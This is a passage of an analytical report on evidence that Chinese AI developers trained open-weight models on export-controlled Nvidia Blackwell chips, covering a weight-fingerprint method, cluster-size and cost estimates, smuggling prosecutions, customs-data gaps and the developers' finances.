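The developers of 24 models had publicly stated what hardware they used, and DePue's method agreed with them every time. One of these models was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matches 152 cores. Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of its training. These results imply, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on similar models is below about 12%. That is reassuring but fairly loose, and the check is most informative about the chip types that are common among the 24.

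Tests on physical chips are more convincing. Antipov (2026) reported in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that DePue ran standard PyTorch on an H100, a B300 and a GB200. The B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched bit for bit. The H100 could not reproduce them. Only 13 rows had survived in Kimi K3, and the GB200 reproduced all 13 from the recovered seed.

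A bit-for-bit match does not depend on a statistical model. Each row of such a table typically holds thousands of numbers, so hundreds of rows would not be identical by accident. It is therefore hard to see how DePue could be wrong about the layout for V4-Flash. The evidence for the other models is more statistical, though 13 out of 13 rows for K3 is close to the same standard.

### Results by developer

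| Developer | Latest model matching Hopper before the switch | Models matching Blackwell | Chip type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 |
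| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

The six Blackwell models probably came from five training runs, because K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with some further training.

Each company's models match Hopper up to some date and Blackwell after it, as one would expect if the companies had replaced their hardware. This pattern supports the method, because a faulty one would be more likely to scatter Blackwell matches among the older models, including those released before Blackwell was on sale.

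The Hopper matches in the table are weak evidence about legality, because an H800, an H100 SXM and an H200 all have 132 active cores and leave the same pattern. DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed that they had used H800s, which they could have bought lawfully.

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) all still match the Hopper pattern. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the model's weights.

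The traces of older chips in Alibaba's weights are surprising, since Megaspeed's records suggest that it paid for tens of thousands of Blackwells in Southeast Asia. One possible explanation comes from Kimi K2.7-Code, a model Moonshot released six weeks before K3. It is built on Hopper-era weights, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot evidently had some access to Blackwells by then and kept building on an older model. Alibaba could be doing the same on a larger scale, in which case the traces of older chips would obscure its use of newer ones. Alibaba could also be using its Blackwells to run models for customers, or to train models whose weights it does not publish.

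The method works only on models whose weights are public, a limitation that affects ByteDance most. Its flagship models are closed, and none of its models appears in the main findings. Yet Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, far more than DePue attributes to any of the four companies he identified.

### How many chips each run needed

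DePue also estimated the size of each cluster by multiplying the number of active parameters (those the model uses on any given token) by the number of training tokens and by 6, then dividing by the work each chip can do in the time available. The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter per token, with two (a multiplication and an addition) to process the token and four to compute the corrections. DePue assumes that chips achieve 35% of their rated speed.

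DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 gives enough figures to check the formula: 37 billion active parameters (out of 671 billion), 14.8 trillion tokens and 2,048 H800s.

- Total work: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Speed of one chip: 35% of the H800's 16-bit rating of 989 trillion operations a second ≈ 346 trillion a second.
- Chip time: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 346 trillion ≈ 9.5 billion seconds, or 2.64 million hours.
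- Chips: about 1,960 for a run of eight weeks, or about 2,620 for six weeks.

DePue gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and the true number was 2,048. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, which is within 1% of the formula's result.

DeepSeek's own figures imply that V3 ran at 34.6% of the 16-bit rating, so an assumption of 35% was bound to give nearly the right answer for V3. The agreement shows that the formula is sound, but not that the Blackwell runs were equally efficient. DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which an H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and a developer that relied even more on low-precision numbers could finish on fewer chips.

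For the Blackwell models, the main unknowns are how much text the developers used and how long training took. Unemployment Labs assumed six to eight weeks for V4-Flash and two to three months for the others.

| Training run | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
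| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The estimate for K3 is 180,000 chip-days, or 2,000 chips running for 90 days or 3,000 for 60. If Moonshot finished in a month, it needed 6,000. The ranges are wide because the number of chips depends on how long training took. The top of V4-Flash's range is 18 times the bottom.

DePue may also have revised the numbers in the first days after publication. Antipov, writing four days later, gives about 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs together, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000, whereas the best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Owen also cites the study under a slightly different title. Any revision makes little difference, because DePue told readers not to put much confidence in the numbers and Antipov's totals lie well inside the original ranges.

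The estimates are still useful as orders of magnitude. Those for the two DeepSeek models total 3,000 to 4,000 chips, which fits The Information's report of several thousand Blackwells. This is weak support for the report, because the ranges for the two models allow anything from 1,000 to 10,500 chips. The estimates are better for ruling out possibilities, since even the lowest figure for K3 is about four times the number of chips in Moonshot's disputed rental contract.

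These figures cover only final training runs. Developers also need chips for experiments, abandoned runs and serving users, so the stock of restricted chips a company can use is probably several times larger than the cluster that trained its best-known model.

### Creating a model and training it

The fingerprint comes from the creation of a model's starting weights. A developer could create those weights on Blackwells and then train the model on other chips or a mixture. Unemployment Labs therefore treats the match as evidence, but not proof, that the model was also trained on Blackwells.

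The inference is a good one because a training program normally starts by creating the weights, on the same machines that will train the model. To create them on a different system, a developer would have to save them to a file, which would be terabytes for a model of K3's size, and load it on the training machines, with little to gain. A team might do this if it tested its program on a few rented Blackwells and then moved to a large cluster of Hopper or Huawei chips. That could account for one model, but it is a strained explanation for five runs at four companies, each of which changed its fingerprint around the time Blackwells became easier to find.

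The opposite mistake is also possible. A model with mostly Hopper-era weights can contain newer work, as K2.7-Code does. Any error in the fingerprints is more likely to understate than overstate how widely Chinese developers use Blackwell.

A second uncertainty is who made the chip. AMD's MI300X, which US rules also keep from China, has 304 processing units, and a user can configure it to use only some of them. DePue confirmed that with 148 or 152 units it produces the same layouts as the two Blackwell types. To tell the makers apart, DePue looked at one calculation that their chips perform slightly differently. Owen reports that V4-Flash's published weights matched Nvidia's answer in 363 of the 377 values where Nvidia's and AMD's answers differ, and matched AMD's in none.

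The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. The argument is somewhat weaker for the four models that match 152 cores, since that is exactly half the cores in an MI300X, and a developer who split each chip in two could have matched it unintentionally. But splitting chips makes little sense when training a very large model, which needs all the memory and speed available. The AMD explanation would not help the companies much anyway, since they would still have used a chip they could not import without a US licence.

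The weights do not show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. A Blackwell chip in Johor leaves the same pattern as one in Inner Mongolia. All five training runs ended before BIS issued its rule on remote access.

### What the type of chip suggests about the route

The weights contain one clue to how the companies got access to the chips. Four of the six models, from three of the five runs, match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72 chips. A rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, needs liquid cooling and draws around 120 kilowatts. The dealers who reportedly supplied DeepSeek preferred eight-chip servers, where the B200 and B300 are usually installed.

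DeepSeek's V4-Flash matches the chips that smugglers reportedly prefer, but its larger model, V4-Pro, does not. DeepSeek therefore apparently had access to two kinds of Blackwell system. It may have had smuggled servers in China and rented racks abroad, but no public evidence shows this.

The 152-core match for Moonshot's K3 fits Kratsios's statement about GB300s better than The Information's conflicting report of eight-chip servers. That report could still be true of a later stage of training or of part of the work, and the trace of a B200 or B300 in K2.7-Code shows that Moonshot could also use that kind of chip.

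Renting abroad is the simplest explanation for the racks. A cluster of 2,000 to 3,000 chips fills 28 to 42 racks, an ordinary order for a commercial data center. INF Tech reportedly got access to 32 racks through an Indonesian telecoms company. Ant Group's match also fits what its affiliate Alibaba appears to have paid for, since the Blackwell systems in Megaspeed's records were priced like racks, though nothing public connects Ant to them. The racks could also be in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad.

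Smugglers may handle racks too. Nanos and colleagues mention a video of GB200 smugglers on the Chinese social network RedNote. A rack comes apart into trays of four chips, and a tray is no harder to hide than a server. Reassembling the rack is harder, because the trays need their cooling loops and the dense cabling that lets all 72 chips work as one. A buyer with enough money and engineers could do it. DeepSeek and Moonshot have good engineers, and the firms that rent to them may too.

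The GB200 and GB300 matches therefore make remote access somewhat more likely for K3, V4-Pro and Ling-3.1-flash than the earlier reporting suggested, but they are far from conclusive. The B200 or B300 matches for V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 are not evidence against remote access, because foreign data centers also rent out eight-chip servers. Serial numbers or power records would distinguish the routes much better than core counts.

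### How others received the study

DePue's own announcement went further than the study, claiming in a post on X "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), in the Polish magazine PC Format, reproduces the post but uses the word "circumstantial" in a later heading. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* called the study strong evidence that the chips were used for training, and TechCrunch, as Owen noted, reported the training as a finding. "Conclusive" is about right for the layout of V4-Flash's starting weights, but too strong for the claim that Blackwells trained all six models, which still rests on inferring that models created on Blackwells were also trained on them.

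DePue put the code and samples of the weights on GitHub so that others could repeat parts of the work. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings as of 16 November. The physical test is cheap to repeat because it takes one rented B300, the recovered seed and the published V4-Flash weights. Replicating the full search would cost more.

The US official who spoke to Reuters in February expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators of American chips before releasing its model. If V4 is that model, DeepSeek left this trace in, most likely because it did not know about it. Developers now know about the trace and can easily avoid it by creating the starting weights on an ordinary processor, where the sequence does not depend on a GPU's cores. They could also overwrite the unused rows before release, though the faint pattern in the other weights would remain.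 The method will probably work best on models that developers began before November 2026. The absence of a fingerprint in a later model will be weak evidence about which chips trained it.

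## Court cases, customs data and estimates of the smuggled stock

A model's weights can show which kind of chip its developer used, but not how the developer got it. Prosecutors and customs officers trace servers from the factory across borders. Their records describe sellers and front companies in detail but seldom identify the company that used the chips. Analysts have used these records to estimate how many restricted chips have reached China, which helps show whether smugglers could have supplied the training runs at issue.

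### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting Super Micro servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers as if for itself. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm put servers into unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

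The defendants allegedly prepared for inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker working on the dummy servers, and prosecutors say the pair used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

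US prosecutors refer to the buyers only as customers in China. They generally avoid naming companies they have not charged. Investigators probably know some of the recipients, because prosecutors describe encrypted messages about where in China the servers should go. Chinese courts are unlikely to identify the buyers, because selling the chips inside China is legal there.

Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI effort, and that Alibaba was one of several end customers, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Alibaba denied any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips at its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

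Import records support the identification of OBON as Company-1. OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply after Super Micro audited Company-1 and paused shipments in October 2024. They climbed again in April and May 2025, when prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers reached China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. No comparable public record supports the claim about Alibaba.

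### Seizures, serial numbers and university tenders

Other cases also do not identify an end user. In a second US case from March 2026, prosecutors accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company to ship to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026). Taiwan has charged nine people over exports of B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

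In June 2026, Malaysian customs announced the seizure of 72 servers in transit at Kuala Lumpur's airport, worth 52.9 million ringgit. The shipper had declared them as "computer components" for re-export within Asia (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, customs officers intercepted another 30 servers, declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Those servers were worth about $400,000 each, a plausible price for eight advanced Nvidia chips, but officials named neither the chip maker nor the recipient (Popular AI, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026).

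Manufacturers can sometimes use serial numbers to trace servers found in China to their first buyer. Gigabyte said on 30 November that servers reportedly found in Shanghai had serial numbers matching shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The match does not show who used the servers in Shanghai.

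Purchases by Chinese universities leave traces in government records. In *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS report on supply routes, Kondi (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. Kondi also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These quantities are far smaller than those in the Super Micro case. Private AI developers, by contrast, do not have to publish tenders, so the only records that regularly name buyers leave out the companies most likely to want thousands of chips.

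### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented computing power to Alibaba, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. The other roughly 50,000 became one of the largest items in estimates of smuggling. Grunewald points out that they would outnumber the approximately 40,000 H200s he estimates have entered mainland China under US licences.

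Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang said the company had counted every one. Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. It told US officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The shortfall of 50,000 chips is therefore disputed, and even if it was real, it would not show that the chips went to China.

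Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how many of the chips Megaspeed had bought. If the claim is accurate, her network alone moved more chips than were involved in all the cases Epoch AI had collected by April 2026.

### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

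Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of the computing power in China and roughly what xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The estimate combines two models. The diversion model starts with public allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the resale model starts with the number of sellers inside China. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates a total, producing a range of results.

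A simplified version of the diversion model, using the middle of each range, shows where its number comes from:

- Super Micro: Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that between half and all of them reached China. The midpoint is about 106,000.
- Megaspeed: the missing chips come to about 111,000, and Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all reached China. The midpoint is about 55,000.
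- Ten smaller cases add about 30,000, for a total of roughly 191,000.
- Epoch AI takes 80% as its central guess for how accurate the reports are, which leaves about 153,000.
- It also assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all diversion. Dividing by 0.25 gives roughly 610,000.

Epoch AI's full diversion model gives a median of 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. In the simplified version, changing that rate from 10% to 80% lowers the total from about 1.5 million to about 190,000, which is nearly the full model's whole range. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments.

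If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the simplified total drops by nearly 30%, to about 430,000. Nvidia's second count became public after Epoch AI published its estimate.

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. About 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Dividing by 0.82, the share of smuggled chips that Epoch AI assumes pass through middlemen, raises the total to about 146,000. The simulation's totals are higher because a few very large sellers can account for much of the trade. Over both years, the resale model gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

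The 82% broker share is the weakest part of the model for studying wealthy buyers. Reporters can find brokers because brokers have to advertise, but a developer that imports chips through its own shell company has strong reasons to keep that secret. If 18% of the central estimate did bypass brokers, that would be about 119,000 H100-equivalents, and large developers would be among the most likely recipients.

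### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates are lower, but their wide ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. One is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the other is from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% range of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | | | |
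| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

(Epoch AI's yearly figures do not add up to its total because medians of skewed distributions do not add.)

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) modelled smuggling through small shell companies that forward modest orders, and through companies that appear to be cloud providers but buy in bulk and send on part of the stock. As a rough check, CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock levels given in the listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data incomplete and probably unreliable.

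The three estimates agree partly because they share inputs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and sales. The Super Micro case strongly affects the two more recent estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the case became public, and the indictment raised it by 30%.

### The gap in Malaysian trade records

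Trade statistics offer a check independent of reporters and prosecutors. Juniewicz's Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because an exporter in Malaysia has a reason to mislabel servers, as in the two shipments that customs officers seized, while the importer in China has much less to hide. If the missing $3.2 billion was all servers, with the same mix of chips and prices as in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or closer to 100,000 if Chinese importers declared black-market prices. Either number would be a substantial part of Epoch AI's central estimate,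 from Malaysia alone.

Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Chinese customs generally record imports by country of origin, while an exporter may know only the next stop. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore count as Malaysian in China's figures and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. The totals are evidence of how much was smuggled, but they contain no company names and so don't show who wanted the chips.

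### What buyers ordered and paid

Brokers have given reporters a few details about their customers. The appliance maker ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. That is more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3, and the buyer was outside the AI industry. The order was so large that Nvidia carried out an on-site inspection, which gives other buyers a reason to split their purchases. Another broker arranged a $103 million order for roughly 2,000 chips.

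Most of the orders that reporters heard about were much smaller. One seller told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the original price, but prices now appear to be above that range. In early December 2026, a server with eight B300 chips cost about $3 million in China, more than double the US price, according to The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026). That price, about $375,000 per chip, was little changed from the asking price in October, before the US restricted remote access.

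### One cluster compared with the whole flow

The top of DePue's best estimate for Kimi K3 is 3,000 chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they come to about 7,500 H100-equivalents, or 1.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled stock. The share is 2.6% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 0.5% at the top. All five runs together would need about 3%.

A comparison limited to recent chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025 and that about half were Blackwells, so a 3,000-chip cluster would be around 2% of the Blackwells smuggled that year. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025 would contain about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly four such clusters.

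One rich buyer could therefore have trained a leading model on a small share of the smuggled chips, so estimates of the total cannot confirm any particular allegation. They would look the same if DeepSeek and Moonshot had bought no smuggled chips.

Getting enough chips into one place is harder than it looks from the total. A buyer relying on orders of 300 would need ten orders to get 3,000 chips, and might have to spread them across several sites, as Moonshot reportedly did.

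Renting chips abroad is the main alternative to smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, more than twice its estimate of the smuggled stock. It doubts that they can train large models there because of the delay in communicating with China. That objection is weak, because the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with one another, inside the data center.

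The cases that Epoch AI collected involve A100s, H100s and B200s, but not the GB200 or GB300, which three of the five training runs match. The evidence of large-scale smuggling is therefore more directly relevant to the other two runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3.

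## What the buyers can spend and whom they employ

A cluster of 3,000 Blackwell chips would be around 2% of the Blackwells that smugglers probably moved in 2025, but few companies could pay for a cluster that size. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are start-ups that depend mainly on investors' money. Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group have large businesses and can pay out of earnings.

### ByteDance's racks in Malaysia and the price of a chip

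The most useful public price for a Blackwell chip comes from a deal that Nvidia considered lawful. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was working with the Southeast Asian company Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. They would hold roughly 36,000 chips and probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters. At $2.5 billion, that is $5 million a system and about $69,400 a chip, which Unemployment Labs rounds to $70,000.

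Aolani would buy the 72-chip racks through Aivres, the server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, and would own and run them. Nvidia had no objection as long as the cluster complied with US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. ByteDance wanted the chips for research outside China and for its customers abroad, and was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, so the order would have made it about 25 times larger. It was unclear who was paying, though they were presumably relying on ByteDance's rent.

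Megaspeed's records suggest a lower price, about $48,000 a chip, if its $3.45 million systems for Alibaba's subsidiary were also 72-chip racks. The Malaysian figure may be higher because it includes networking and storage, or because prices rose between the two deals. The higher figure is the safer estimate for a training cluster, which needs a fast network.

DePue's best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 chips, the most of the five training runs. At $70,000 each, they would cost $140 million to $210 million; Unemployment Labs gives the cost as $150 million to $200 million. The chips for all five runs would cost roughly $460 million to $650 million. The number of chips is a much bigger source of error in these estimates than the price. DePue's full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips, which would cost $70 million to $560 million.

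One training run accounts for only a small part of the chips' purchase price. A $70,000 chip that lasts four years costs about $2 per hour. K3 needed an estimated 180,000 chip-days, or 4.3 million chip-hours, so the run used about $9 million worth of chips, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. The obstacle for a small company is raising the other $130 million to $200 million up front, which it can avoid by renting.

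### What the black market adds

In early December 2026, the B300 cost about $375,000 a chip in China, more than five times the Malaysian rate. At that price, a cluster of 3,000 would cost $1.1 billion.

The developers probably paid much less, because they must have had their chips by the first half of 2026, before much of that year's rise in black-market prices. If Blackwell servers tripled in price over the year to October, as H200 servers roughly did, a server would have cost about $1 million in late 2025, or $125,000 a chip. That is 1.8 times the Malaysian price, within Epoch AI's range for resale prices. At that price, K3's cluster would have cost $250 million to $375 million.

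Smuggling accounts for only part of the later price increase. The December price in China was a little more than double the US price, which implies that a B300 server cost well over $1 million in the United States too. The B300 is newer and more expensive than the chips in the Malaysian racks, and the shortage had evidently raised prices everywhere.

For a buyer of 3,000 chips, the difference between $70,000 and $375,000 per chip comes to more than $900 million. This gives the company a strong financial reason to rent abroad, in addition to the legal one, if it can get access.

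### The start-ups' capital

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it closed a funding round of more than $7 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, and the largest other backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). By September investors valued DeepSeek at around $74 billion.

Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 from backers including Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). After K3 came out in July, it raised another $3.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion it had sought, at a valuation of $35 billion (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars).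 A further round valued the company at about $50 billion by October, and it planned to raise up to $5 billion more on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early 2027, according to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026). Kitson also reported that Chinese agencies had opened data-security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could delay the listing.

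MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In July it raised about $2 billion after costs by selling HK$9.5 billion of new shares and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds.

The table compares this capital with DePue's best estimate of each company's largest cluster, valued at the Malaysian price and at the black-market price of December 2026.

| Developer and model | New capital, May–July 2026 | Cluster at $70,000 a chip | Cluster at $375,000 a chip |
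|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | over $7 billion | $140–175 million | $750–940 million |
| Moonshot AI (K3) | over $5.5 billion | $140–210 million | $750 million–1.1 billion |
| MiniMax (M3) | about $2 billion | $35–42 million | $190–225 million |

Each cluster costs 4% or less of the new capital at the lower price and no more than about a fifth at the higher one. But most of this money arrived too late to pay for the chips in the table. DeepSeek released V4 in April and closed its round in June. If it had 4,000 smuggled Blackwells in December 2025, in line with The Information's report, they cost about $500 million at $125,000 each. That money would have had to come from Liang or from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he founded, which financed DeepSeek from the start. It is a lot for a company without outside investors, which makes it more likely that DeepSeek rented at least some of the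 chips.

Moonshot closed its May funding round about two months before it released K3, so training must have been nearly finished by then. The new capital therefore indicates what the start-ups can buy next more than how they paid for the models they have released.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, argues that Washington restricted chips but not capital, citing the work of Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, among other banks, on Moonshot's listing. That description is accurate, but it is doubtful that cutting off Western capital would have changed much, because the named investors in the May round were all Chinese.

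Sales could not have paid for these clusters. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection of a year's sales from current subscriptions and contracts, was $200 million in April and reached $300 million in June (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026)). At the Malaysian price, K3's cluster would cost about half to two-thirds of that. Demand for K3 exceeded what Moonshot could serve, and by September the company was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model for a share of revenue. Such deals would let Moonshot earn money from K3 on chips the American companies already own and keep its own chips for training.

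### MiniMax's accounts

MiniMax has to publish accounts, so its budget is the easiest to examine. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $116.6 million and spent $296.9 million on research and development, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Research spending more than doubled in a year, mainly because the company paid more for cloud computing to train its models. It had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, before the July fundraising.

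MiniMax employed 568 people full-time and paid them $68.9 million over the six months, including share awards. That is about $121,000 each, or more than $240,000 a year. The main expense is computing power, and the whole payroll was less than a quarter of research spending.

In its draft listing prospectus, MiniMax reported cloud costs for training of 266.5% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, or about $142 million. That was 79% of its research spending. If cloud training made up the same share of research spending in the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent about $235 million on it.

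The final training run for MiniMax-M3 can account for very little of this spending. DePue's estimate of 500 to 600 chips for two to three months comes to about a million chip-hours, or roughly $4 million if each chip rents for $4 an hour, which is a guess. At that rent, $235 million would pay for about 13,500 chips running continuously for six months, more than 20 times M3's estimated cluster. The rest of the money went to experiments, discarded runs, further training of finished models, and MiniMax's video and speech systems. Some of the rented chips may have been older or Chinese. Unemployment Labs thinks the four companies it identified have probably spent billions of dollars in total on export-controlled GPUs. MiniMax's bills make that plausible but don't show how much of the money went to restricted chips.

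MiniMax also began to buy equipment. The value of its property and equipment rose from $1.6 million at the end of 2025 to $74.9 million six months later. MiniMax did not itemise the purchases, but if all of the equipment were chips, $74.9 million would be enough for about 1,070 Blackwells at $70,000 each. Equipment worth $75 million depreciates by about $1.25 million a month over a five-year life. MiniMax recorded only $2.3 million of depreciation in the half-year, so it had owned most of the equipment for less than two months. The purchases probably came too late for M3, which it released in June.

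MiniMax's prepayments and similar assets grew much more, from $17 million to $266 million. The increase could come from advance payments for computing power, like those Alibaba's subsidiary made to Megaspeed, but MiniMax did not explain it. The company reported no significant commitments to buy equipment, which is consistent with a plan to keep renting most of what it uses.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group

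A cluster the size of K3's is a minor purchase for the large groups. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. At that rate, it would spend $210 million, the upper estimate for K3's cluster at the Malaysian price, in a little over four days. Its subsidiary Apex reportedly prepaid $4.2 billion for computing power in Southeast Asia, enough to buy 60,000 Blackwells at $70,000 each.

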